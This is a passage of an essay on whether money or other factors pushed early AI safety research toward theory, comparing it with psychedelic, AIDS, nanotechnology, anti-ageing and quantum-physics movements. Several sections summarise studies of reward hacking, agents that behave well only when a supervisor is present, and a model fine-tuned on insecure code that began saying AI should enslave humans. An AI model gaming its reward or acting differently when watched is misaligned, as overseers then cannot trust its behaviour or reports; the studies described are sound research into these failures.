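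The shortage of money was less severe than the $105 million in requests suggests. After Open Philanthropy added its $1,186,000, the program could fund every proposal that the reviewers considered strongest. Open Philanthropy thought that about eight projects had been below the cutoff before it contributed, and judged from their first reports that six were going fairly well. It had also become more worried that some applicants were describing their existing research as safety work without changing it. Funding these applicants would not change their research methods.

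Others thought the field could use much more money. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, guessed that it could have productively used $10 million to $25 million that year, and wrote that the Future of Life Institute could easily have given away twice as much as it did. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that Open Philanthropy would have added more if it had seen more grants worth making.

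### The first experimental papers

Dario Amodei had told Karnofsky in 2011 that the idea of friendly AI might not apply to whatever actually happened. Five years later, at Google, he led an attempt to restate the danger in terms of programs that people were already building. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today", and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

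1. Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to reach the mess.
2. Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: it must learn which lost objects to keep, although it can ask people only now and then.
4. Safe exploration: it should try out different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
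5. Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

The paper contains no experimental results. Much of it is careful armchair reasoning similar to Yudkowsky's. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer might penalize the robot for any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is unsafe for a robot carrying a heavy box. Unlike with the earlier essays, a programmer could try each of these ideas in a small simulation the same week.

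Amodei and colleagues also suggested why so few people had studied side effects and reward hacking before. Simple programs in simple environments have few chances to cause side effects, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way. This supports the view that earlier researchers had nothing suitable to study. However, safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature, so research on some of the five problems had not depended on deep learning.

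#### Learning from comparisons

The best-known early experiment came a year later, from OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score. A person watched two clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the program used the predictions as its reward. As the program practiced, it produced new clips for the person to compare.

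The network gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted chance that the person will prefer the first is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give 73 percent. If the person chooses the second clip instead, training adjusts the network to rate clips like it more highly.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. On a driving game, the program did better than one trained in the ordinary way, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. In less than an hour, with 900 comparisons, the researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring rule. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's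 time. The researchers ran each one only once per task, so luck may have affected individual results.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day on a rented computer and $36 for five hours of work at the US minimum wage. The Singularity Institute could have paid this $61 even in its poorest year. The larger expense was the salaries of the six researchers, who also had to design the method and run many comparisons to find out which parts of it mattered.

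One of those comparisons is relevant to the old argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. In 2004 Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the program recognizing human happiness would keep learning. Christiano and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing feedback given throughout training with feedback collected only at the start, using a program in place of the person. With early feedback only, the player in the game Pong sometimes learned just part of what its trainers wanted. It learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. Feedback during training helped to prevent this.

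#### Games on a ten-by-ten grid

In November 2017 DeepMind released a set of tests that needed far less computing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) covers eight safety problems with simple games on grids of at most ten squares by ten. In each game the agent sees a reward, while the researchers keep a score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they actually want.

In the boat race, an agent earns three points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. It is supposed to go around the track, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Leike and colleagues point out that the reward breaks the rule that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The same kind of flaw led the bicycle agent of 1998 to ride in circles.

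In another game, the agent can take a shortcut across a marked square. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, a supervisor is present and the agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present, so an agent that behaves well only when watched gets a good reward and a poor hidden score. Charles Ofria's digital organisms had behaved this way about 15 years earlier.

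Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, each using a network with only two layers of 100 units. They ran each agent 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to make the results steadier. Both agents learned to earn the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores where the two differed. The researchers admitted that this was unsurprising, because nothing in the agents' design allowed them to find out the hidden score. The games were valuable because other people could use them to test proposed solutions.

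An ordinary desktop could have trained networks of this size, and people had known some of the relevant learning methods since the early 1990s. So neither the price of computing nor a lack of suitable programs can explain why nobody in the safety field built these games before 2017.

### Money without deep learning, and deep learning without money

Donations to AI safety and the success of deep learning both grew quickly after 2012, so either could have led to the new experiments. In a few cases, only one of the two was present.

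Donations alone did not lead the Singularity Institute to run experiments on learning programs. Its donations grew five years before deep learning began to win image recognition contests, and it kept to other work for several years after the first wins.

Other researchers worked on deep learning without any safety money. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, found that they could make a neural network misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Leike and colleagues cite this among the evidence that learning programs are fragile. If Farquhar's figures for 2014 are right, safety donors were not funding any deep learning work when the finding came out. Szegedy's group had salaries and computers, but their employer was paying them to work on image recognition.

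In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people train a program by giving it feedback, work that Christiano and colleagues mention in their 2017 paper. The tasks were much simpler than Atari games, and the program could learn them quickly. Someone at the Singularity Institute could have run a similar experiment at the time, though not one on the scale of the 2017 experiment.

These cases suggest that having programs worth studying, and people trained to study them, mattered more than donations. But there are too few cases to settle the question, and researchers outside the safety field were not choosing between running an experiment and writing an essay on superintelligence.

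The careers of individual researchers come closer to a controlled comparison, because a person's interests and abilities change less than their employer does. Paul Christiano helped to prove the theorem about cooperating programs for MIRI. In 2015 he received $50,000 from the Future of Life Institute to work on how people could oversee an AI. Two years later he was leading the experiment on human preferences at OpenAI. Shane Legg worked on the theory of AIXI as a doctoral student and later co-wrote both 2017 experimental papers. Both men took up experiments after joining companies that had money as well as large learning programs and skilled engineers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of funding.

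The two causes are also hard to separate because deep learning was expensive to develop. Companies paid, for commercial reasons, for the faster chips, the software and the years of research that made it work. In that sense a shortage of money did hold back experiments before 2012, but the amount needed was on the scale of an entire industry's research budget.

In early 2017, Farquhar thought that the field was also short of senior researchers who could lead work on the problems in Amodei's paper, and that it should do more to develop them. Money could arrive quickly, as Musk's gift had within a few days of a conference, but a university takes years to train someone who can run a laboratory.

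### What a small budget buys now

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of the effects of training a language model to do one narrow bad thing. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with a hidden security flaw. The examples were only about code, but afterward the model sometimes told users that AI should enslave humans, or gave them dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

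They also tested why this happened. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same flaws did not have this effect. The model was evidently learning something about the intention behind the code, which few people had predicted. An essayist could have imagined the result but could not have shown that it happened or how often.

OpenAI charged customers $25 per million tokens, or word fragments, to train GPT-4o in this way. If the examples averaged 500 tokens each, going through them once cost about $75. The researchers trained many models, and their salaries cost far more, but a graduate student could afford the computing for one run.

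Two university researchers, Çağatan and Zhao, have since repeated the grid games with language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave four models the grids as text and told them which moves they could make, but not the purpose of the game. Each model played each of the nine games 100 times, for up to 50 moves a game, which is at most 45,000 decisions per model. If a decision took 1,000 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5-mini would have used up to 45 million tokens, which would have cost about $90 at OpenAI's launch price of $2 per million.

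In the boat race, GPT-5-mini found the old loophole, stepping back and forth over one arrow, and its hidden score averaged 12.7. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 sailed around the track instead and averaged 48.4, roughly the maximum. On the supervision game, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The two differ by 30 points whenever the model takes the shortcut unsupervised, so the gap of 14.7 means it did so in about half of all games, which is nearly every game without a supervisor. It also took the shortcut when the supervisor was there, so it was not hiding the behavior and may not have understood what the square meant.

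Çağatan and Zhao found another misleading score. Qwen3 did very well in a game about whether an agent will let people switch it off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect and had walked into it on purpose.

To test whether the model was cheating or just hadn't been told the rules, Çağatan and Zhao told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so ignorance of the goal was a large part of the problem, though it still scored less than half as much as the best model. They then trained smaller models on the visible reward, and the hidden scores did not improve.

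These researchers did run short of money. They halved the length of the games to save computing, and budget limits restricted some runs on the largest model they trained. But they responded by running a smaller experiment, although under the original claim they would have turned to theory. They could do this because companies had already spent enormous sums training the models and would rent them out for a few dollars, whereas the Singularity Institute had no such models to rent.

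### Funding by 2024, and whether theorists are short of money

Grants for AI safety came to roughly $111 million in 2024, according to an informal count of the main funders' published awards. This is more than 60 times Farquhar's total for 2014, but the two figures are not directly comparable because his covered spending by institutes, while the 2024 figure covers grants and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough estimate of that spending at four companies in 2023 was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

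| Source of grants in 2024 | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | $13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.0 |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | $9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $3.0 |
| Others | $2.5 |

In 2016 Gaensbauer thought it plausible, though far from certain, that funding would pass $100 million in 2017 or 2018, but it didn't do so until several years later.

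The count is by funder, so it doesn't show the overall split between theory and experiment, but some programs specified topics. OpenAI asked for work on topics such as interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its answers. The AI Safety Fund was mainly for new ways to test models for dangerous behavior, and the National Science Foundation asked for ways to monitor and inspect learning systems. Together these programs account for about $23 million, a fifth of the total, and most of the work they describe requires a trained model. Theorists could apply to some of them, but the calls were written largely for experimenters.

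Theory may therefore now be harder to fund than experimental work, the reverse of the original claim. A theorist still needs only a salary, but depends on a funder who believes that theory will help. Open Philanthropy gave more in 2024 than all other sources combined, so a theorist it turned down had far less money left to apply for. Other funders offered small grants. The typical AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was about $25,000, enough to support one person for some months but not to build a group.

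The decline of theory at MIRI is not evidence that theorists are short of money, since MIRI had millions in reserve at the time. Better evidence would be theory proposals that funders praised but rejected for lack of money, or trained theorists who moved to experiments because only experiments paid.

### How funders shape the field

Sociologists and other outside scholars have begun to study where the field's ideas and money come from. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities with shared moral convictions. The main ones were effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. The paper examines the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions.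 In its account, these activities reinforce each other because the community recruits people who share its concerns, and their research then supports those concerns.

The grants of 2015 fit this description in part. GiveWell disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with MIRI's executive director, that MIRI's former director worked for GiveWell, and that five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where another GiveWell analyst had worked. Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 proposals in the first review round. Ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would probably have failed without his support. The following year, Amodei helped set the agenda for experimental work.

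But most of the winners came from ordinary university departments. Open Philanthropy counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or organizations within effective altruism, and GiveWell thought the reviewers had favored neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety field. A small community may have chosen the subject, but it paid lawyers, economists and roboticists to study it with their own methods.

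Shared beliefs also do not explain very well why some researchers chose theory and others chose experiment. Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought that advanced AI could be disastrous, knew many of the same people and had worked on some of the same theorems. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI's mathematics and also paid for experimental work elsewhere. If donors' beliefs had determined the method, researchers with the same donors should have done more similar work.

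Ahmed and colleagues' argument is more persuasive about which dangers the field studies than about which methods it uses. A funder who cares most about human extinction would sooner pay for research on whether an AI might resist being switched off than on whether it treats job applicants fairly, but researchers can study either subject with theorems or experiments.

Private donors can also influence government funding. After the 2015 program, Stuart Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation (NSF) to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy believed that an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research. The NSF's later safety program, which accounts for $10 million in the 2024 count, got half of its first $10 million from Open Philanthropy. A university researcher with a government grant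 for AI safety may therefore be spending money from a private donor who helped choose the topic.

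## How other movements with little money chose their methods

AI safety gained funding in the same years that learning programs improved, so its history alone is not enough to fully separate the effect of money from the effect of having something to study. Comparisons with other small movements can help, because several had little money but plenty to study. The five compared here are the campaigns for psychedelic medicine, for molecular nanotechnology and against ageing, the drug trials that patients and local doctors organized during the AIDS epidemic, and the 1970s revival of interest in the foundations of quantum physics.

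Some of these were advocacy-to-research movements, which begin by campaigning for an idea and later do or fund research on it. U.S. prices rose by about half between 1988 and 2002, the year of Yudkowsky's appeal, so it helps to convert their budgets into 2002 dollars using the consumer price index.

### Two ideas from sociology

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross tried to explain in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005) why new schools of thought emerge and succeed. By a scientific or intellectual movement they mean an organized effort to pursue a research program that other people in the field resist. MIRI took an interest in the theory, and its director interviewed Frickel for its website. Muehlhauser, in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists four propositions:

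1. A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high status are unhappy with the main ideas in their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as grants, jobs, rare equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when it has places, such as laboratories and conferences, where members can spend time with possible recruits.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that matter to people already in the field.

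None of these is about research methods. The second implies that a poor movement will struggle, but a struggling movement could run small experiments as easily as it could write essays. The fourth is more useful here, because a movement that has to win over a particular audience has a reason to produce the kind of evidence that audience respects, such as trials for a drug regulator or arguments for philosophers.

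Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that Frickel and Gross list general conditions without showing how particular institutions, networks and sources of money changed particular ideas. This gap matters when explaining the choice of methods by funding, because "access to resources" would cover both a grant that changes which study somebody does and one that pays for more of what they were already doing.

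The other idea is "undone science", the term Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use in *Undone Science* for research that a social movement considers worthwhile but that nobody has funded, finished or paid attention to. In their account, governments and companies set the agenda for most research funding, and research is increasingly expensive, so studies that would help a movement challenge them tend not to happen. They allow for exceptions, including projects that need no outside funding.

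They also describe some research as "undoable". Environmental campaigners in the Great Lakes region argued that regulators could never test tens of thousands of chlorine compounds one at a time. Regulators lacked the resources, but the job was also technically infeasible, so a larger budget would not have been enough. The campaigners wanted the government to treat the compounds as a single class.

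This suggests that movements will press for a missing study, or do it themselves, if they want the result and the study is possible. If the study is impossible, they have to argue without it.

### Monkeys, spinal taps and a drug regulator

The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) was about as poor as the early Singularity Institute, but it paid for experiments almost from the start. Rick Doblin founded it in 1986, the year after the US Drug Enforcement Administration placed MDMA (ecstasy) in the most restrictive legal category. MAPS reported in a 1990 newsletter that its budget had averaged about $45,000 a year over the previous three years, or $68,000 in 2002 dollars. Everyone involved was a volunteer, and the organization was "contained on one Macintosh computer".

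Doblin wanted MDMA to become a legal medicine, which required approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA would not allow tests on people, even terminally ill patients, because it feared that the drug damaged the brain. The neurologist George Ricaurte had done some of the rat studies that prompted this fear. Shroder (2014), in *Earthquakes and Rainbows*, recounts that Doblin telephoned Ricaurte and offered to buy him monkeys.

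Ricaurte first gave the monkeys 5 milligrams of MDMA per kilogram of body weight, about three times a typical therapeutic dose. Two weeks later, serotonin receptors in two brain regions had fallen by about a fifth. Doblin asked him to look for a dose that did no lasting damage. Eight doses of 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, spread over four months, had no detectable effect on the neurons.

Doblin also found a way to study MDMA without giving it to anyone, by recruiting friends who had already taken it. About 20 of them, who had used it 95 times on average, let doctors at Stanford draw fluid from their spines, and Doblin volunteered first. Their fluid had 32 percent less of a chemical that the body makes from serotonin than the fluid of people who had never used MDMA. The difference could have come from other drugs, or could have existed beforehand if people with low serotonin tend to take risks.

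Doblin did not have permission for the experiment he wanted, so he ran cheaper ones on the nearest available substitutes. The scientists already had laboratories, so he did not need his own. In August 1988, MAPS (1988) reported having 75 supporters and sending out checks for $12,250 in one day. Most of that paid for research, and some went to consultants who would help MAPS negotiate with the FDA.

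Unlike essays, experiments could also produce results that helped the other side. Ricaurte had already published his finding of damage at the higher dose, and would not publish the reassuring result separately. A Yale psychologist privately told Doblin that travel and stress might explain some of the volunteers' low scores on cognitive tests, but the published paper warned of possible impairment and did not mention the travel. Shroder tells this largely from Doblin's point of view, and Ricaurte might well describe it differently, but MAPS had still paid for data that its opponents could use.

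MAPS came closest to giving up experiments in its poorest year. MAPS (1992) lists income of $28,860 for the year to May 1992 and less than $800 of spending on three research projects. Its biggest expense was repaying a loan from Doblin. Even so, volunteers spent the year working on a plan for a clinical trial by the psychiatrist Charles Grob. According to MAPS's *It Started as a Dream*, the FDA accepted the plan in 1992 after rejecting five others. Doblin then guessed that three studies of MDMA in people would cost $120,000, or about $51,000 each in 2002 dollars.

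| Year to May | Income | Income in 2002 dollars | Spending on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $28,860 | $38,000 | $780 |
| 1993 | $113,962 | $146,000 | No figure |
| 1994 | $106,650 | $133,000 | $10,930 |
| 1995 | $107,184 | $130,000 | $48,680 |
| 1996 | $190,330 | $225,000 | $84,169 |

MAPS's income jumped in 1993 because of new members, conference tickets and, according to its *FY 1993 Financial Report*, the first foundation grants in its history. Between 1994 and 1996 its yearly spending rose by about $103,000, and 71 percent of the increase went to research. When the Singularity Institute's income grew, the institute mostly paid more people to write.

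However, some of this "research" was opinion polling and protest. MAPS (1996) says its top priority was a trial of marijuana for AIDS patients who were losing weight. The FDA had approved the trial, and a donor had pledged $50,000 for it in 1993. But the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a government agency, refused to supply the marijuana, which MAPS could not buy elsewhere. MAPS spent $24,200 on surveys of voters in Alaska and Washington State and helped organize a protest at one of the agency's conferences.

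A lack of money did stop another project. MAPS gave $25,000 for a safety study of ibogaine, a possible addiction treatment, that covered very low doses in six people. The researchers used the results to apply for the more than $500,000 they needed to finish. The same government agency turned them down in August 1996. Ibogaine research on people in the United States then stopped, but none of the researchers switched to theoretical work.

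MAPS paid about $22,000 toward Grob's trial over its last two years. The whole trial must have cost more, since that sum would not have covered a university psychiatrist's time and the use of a hospital. Like Ronald Arkin's work on armed robots, the trial was affordable partly because somebody else paid for the people and the building.

Donors had some influence on which experiments MAPS ran. *What happens with donations to MAPS* (Doblin, 1991) reported that several potential donors had decided not to join because they objected to animal research. MAPS had spent nothing on animal studies the previous year and planned none. It also let donors direct an entire gift to a project they liked. These preferences moved money between experiments, and Doblin did not report anyone asking for less experimental work.

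The FDA's approval process is the simplest explanation for MAPS's choice of method. One reason MAPS (1993) gave for concentrating on MDMA was that each completed study added to its FDA file and brought approval closer. An essay on the benefits of psychedelics would not have added to that file.

The method also stayed the same as the budget grew. MAPS has raised more than $150 million since its founding and funded 18 clinical trials (MAPS, 2026). It spent $15.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, well over 100 times its early budget after inflation. A trial of cannabis for veterans was still among its priorities that year. The audience for this research is still the FDA, which rejected the first application for MDMA therapy in August 2024 (*Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, Yale Journal on Regulation). The company MAPS created to develop the drug, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals,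 applied again in the third quarter of 2026 (Derman, 2026, *Q3 2026 Recap*).

### Trials in doctors' offices

AIDS activists faced the same regulator in the 1980s and had far less time. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells their story in *Impure Science* (1996). A form of pneumonia was killing many people with AIDS, and some doctors believed patients could prevent it by inhaling a mist of the drug pentamidine. In 1987 the activist Michael Callen asked Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, to recommend preventive treatment to doctors. Fauci declined because there was too little data.

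Patients and their doctors then collected the data themselves. Callen had helped start the Community Research Initiative in New York, and doctors in San Francisco had formed the County Community Consortium. Both groups tested the drug in ordinary clinics and practices instead of large research hospitals. The San Francisco group assigned 408 people to one of three dosing schedules and found that 300 milligrams every four weeks worked best. The trial had no placebo group, because many patients and doctors thought it wrong to leave anyone unprotected. In 1989 the FDA approved the treatment based on community trials.

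This is a clear example of a movement completing undone science. The activists knew which study was missing, and an official with the power to help them had told them why it mattered. Their costs were low because the doctors were already seeing the patients, and the drug's manufacturer helped pay.

The case also weakens the explanation based on skills. Many of the activists Epstein describes had no scientific training, but they learned enough about trial design and virology to argue with the researchers. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* calls such people "lay experts" and describes how associations of patients with rare diseases later won attention for research that medicine had neglected. People can learn the skills their audience demands if they want the result badly enough. Yudkowsky also taught himself a great deal, but nobody had told him he needed to know how to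 run an experiment.

The San Francisco group's doctors, led by Donald Abrams, also wanted to run the marijuana trial that MAPS supported. They had shown that they could organize a trial that satisfied the FDA, and they had pledges of money, but they could not run the marijuana trial without a legal supply of the drug.

### Machines that nobody could build

Eric Drexler's campaign for molecular nanotechnology looks much more like early AI safety. Drexler proposed tiny machines, called assemblers, that would build things by bonding atoms one at a time. He described the general idea in a 1981 paper he wrote alone. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, and started the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson. He published a long technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

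Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. He tried to work out what the laws of physics would allow, without waiting for anyone to be able to build it. One of the questions was whether heat would shake an assembler's tip too much for it to place an atom accurately. In any one direction, the typical displacement of the tip is

σ = √(*k*T / *s*)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *s* is the stiffness of the arm holding the tip. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, the displacement is about 0.02 nanometers, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom, so heat alone would not rule out the machine. The calculation doesn't show how to make the arm, or whether the atoms would bond as the designer intended.

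Drexler's calculations cost little, and it is hard to see what an assembler experiment could have been in 1986. Experiments on single atoms soon became possible. In 1989 Don Eigler, who had the resources of a corporate laboratory at IBM, spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. He used a scanning tunneling microscope, which can detect and move atoms with a fine tip. Either a shortage of money or the lack of an assembler to test would explain why Drexler did theory, so we can't tell from this case which was the reason.

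Later events suggest that the absence of a working machine limited Drexler's work on nanotechnology. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, recounts that when the US government began a large nanotechnology program, it mostly left Drexler out and sidelined his ideas in favor of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. The money went to researchers who could already make and measure what they studied.

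The Foresight Institute's income can be roughly compared with that of MAPS. The figures extracted in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* start in 2010, when the institute received $136,880, or about $113,000 in 2002 dollars. That is a little less than MAPS received in 1994 or 1995, when it was paying for a clinical trial. The institute was already 24 years old in 2010, so the figure doesn't show what Drexler could afford in 1986. The institute's income reached $9.4 million in 2024.

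Drexler also had a different audience. Muehlhauser, looking for lessons for AI safety, noticed that advocates of nanotechnology sought popular attention before they had done much technical work. They also spoke dismissively of chemistry, the field most able to supply recruits. Chemists resented the publicity and kept them out. A popular audience does not ask for laboratory results, so addressing the public early may have made it easier to continue with theory. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much any of this mattered, since doubts about whether assemblers could work might alone explain the slow growth.

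### From papers to cells

Of the five movements, the campaign against ageing is the best example of a method changing when money arrived. Aubrey de Grey trained as a computer scientist and worked with a genetics database at Cambridge University. In the late 1990s and early 2000s he wrote theoretical papers and a book on how damage accumulates in the body. He proposed to repair the damage directly, a program he called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS).

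In 2003 de Grey and the entrepreneur David Gobel started the Methuselah Foundation, which offered a prize to scientists who extended the lives of mice. A prize is a good way for a small group to encourage experiments, because competitors pay for their own laboratories and the group pays only if one of them succeeds. The first winner, Andrzej Bartke, had bred a mouse that lived for almost five years.

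Many biologists were unimpressed by the theory. In 2005, 28 of them wrote in the journal *EMBO Reports* that none of de Grey's proposed treatments had been shown to extend the life of any organism. They wanted experimental results, which he could not produce through theoretical work alone.

Peter Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation in September 2006, about $3.1 million in 2002 dollars. The foundation used donations to pay university laboratories to look for bacterial enzymes that could break down waste in human cells. The SENS Foundation separated from it in 2009 and set up its own laboratory in California. Aubrey de Grey later gave the SENS Foundation about $13 million from an inheritance. In 2016 its researchers reported restoring some of the lost function in human cells with a genetic defect by putting working copies of two mitochondrial genes into the nucleus.

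Thiel was also the Singularity Institute's largest donor in those years, but the institute continued to produce mainly prose. His money paid for bench work at de Grey's foundation and essays at the institute, so his taste cannot have decided the method in both. But his $3.5 million pledge to the foundation was 28 times what he gave the institute in 2007, and the comparison is not evidence of what the institute would have done with that much money.

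The cost of biology experiments probably explains why de Grey needed the money and Doblin did not. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that setting up even one laboratory scientist was expensive. The treatments de Grey had in mind also required years of work on cells before anyone could try them in a mouse, so money was plausibly what limited him. Doblin could buy a useful answer from an existing laboratory for a few thousand dollars.

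### A newsletter and an experiment

In the 1970s, physicists who studied what quantum mechanics means had few places to publish and little hope of a job. David Kaiser describes them in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011). Some of them wrote for *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed newsletter that a Swiss philosophical association began to circulate in 1973. It was a place for informal discussion of ideas not ready for a journal, much as the SL4 mailing list was 30 years later.

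One of its contributors, John Clauser, had already carried out a famous experiment on whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. In 1964 John Bell had shown how to test a version of this idea, and in 1969 Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt made the test more practical.

Two particles fly apart to two detectors. Each detector has two settings, and each measurement gives either +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle already carries an answer for both settings, and that the choice of setting at one detector cannot affect the other. Call the first particle's answers *A* and *A′*, and the second's *B* and *B′*. Then consider the quantity

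*A*(*B* − *B′*) + *A′*(*B* + *B′*)

If *B* and *B′* are equal, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. If they differ, the second is zero and the first is +2 or −2. The whole quantity is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between those numbers. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, for some settings, which turned a disagreement that had seemed purely philosophical into one about a number.

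Clauser did the experiment at Berkeley with Stuart Freedman, a graduate student. Clauser had been hired to work on astronomy, but his employer, Charles Townes, let him spend part of his time on the experiment. They adapted equipment from an earlier experiment by Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins and collected spare parts from around the university. In 1972 they reported results that agreed with quantum mechanics and violated the version of Bell's inequality they tested. Fifty years later, Clauser shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

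Kocher and Commins had measured similar pairs of photons in the 1960s, but only with their filters parallel or at right angles, and those angles cannot test Bell's limit. Suitable equipment had therefore existed for several years. Bell's theorem provided a reason to turn the filters to other angles, which the earlier experiment had lacked. Theory did come before the experiment in this case, but it was short and specified exactly what to measure.

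Like Clauser, Robin Hanson and Bill Hibbard had salaries for other work, but they only argued about their unusual interest. Clauser had trained as an experimenter and had a borrowed laboratory, which explains some of the difference. He also had a prediction that could be proved wrong, which Yudkowsky and Hibbard never drew from their argument over smiley faces.

Bell, Shimony and Clauser all wrote for the newsletter *Epistemological Letters*, partly because some journal editors disliked the subject, the foundations of quantum mechanics. Cheap, informal publication suited people on the edge of their profession, whether or not they also worked in a laboratory. The Singularity Institute's reliance on mailing lists is therefore weak evidence that it could not afford anything else.

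### Budget, audience or something to study

Budget is the worst predictor of whether a movement chose theory or experiment. MAPS paid for animal research on about $68,000 a year in 2002 dollars, which is within the range of the Singularity Institute's income from 2002 to 2004. Clauser used other people's equipment, and the AIDS doctors used their own medical practices. De Grey is the only clear case of someone moving from theory to experiment because donations grew, and his experiments were expensive. Budget seems to determine the method when the cheapest useful experiment costs more than a movement can raise or borrow.

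Having something to study better explains which movements ran experiments. Drugs, patients, mice and photons all existed, and people in those four movements experimented sooner or later. Assemblers did not exist, and Drexler's work remained theoretical. But this factor doesn't explain well when the experiments began. Mice were available throughout de Grey's years of writing papers, and pairs of photons were available before anyone used them to test Bell's idea.

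Whether something suitable to study exists is also partly a matter of judgment. Doblin wanted to study patients taking MDMA, but the FDA had forbidden it, so he accepted monkeys and former users as substitutes. Proteins existed, and Drexler's 1981 paper suggested designing new ones as a first step toward assemblers. Similarly, a learning program from 2005 was a poor substitute for a superhuman AI, but somebody could have tested it.

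A movement's audience helps to explain which movements look for a substitute. The FDA and Fauci told activists that they lacked data, and the activists collected some. Biologists told de Grey much the same thing. Frickel and Gross's fourth proposition fits these cases well if it is extended to cover methods. It fits nanotechnology less well, because chemists also demanded evidence from Drexler, but he could not provide it.

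The cases suggest that having something to study makes experiments possible, and that a demanding audience makes people willing to run imperfect ones. Of the three factors, having something to study best separates the movements that ran experiments from those that didn't, though only by a little. The Singularity Institute had no working example of the AI it feared. Before 2011 it depended on readers and donors who found arguments persuasive, and no regulator could stop its plans for lack of data. Even in 2004, it could have found a few thousand dollars to fund a graduate student in someone else's laboratory, which would have been the equivalent of Doblin's monkeys.

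Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that a movement wants but that has not been done. Small experiments on learning programs do not fit that description, because the institute did not ask for them. Frickel and colleagues also mention "negative knowledge", which people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing. They expect established scientists and elites to see a movement's questions that way, but here the movement's own institute regarded some research on building AI as too dangerous to publish.

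Five cases can support only a tentative ranking of the three possible causes, because one different choice could change it. The five are also well known, and a movement that wanted to run experiments, failed to raise the money and dissolved would probably have left no history to read. Leaving out such failures makes budget look less important than it was. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies do not produce general knowledge, and hoped for studies that compare many movements. A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every charity founded in one decade to promote a neglected scientific idea, and record each one's budget and audience before looking at its methods.

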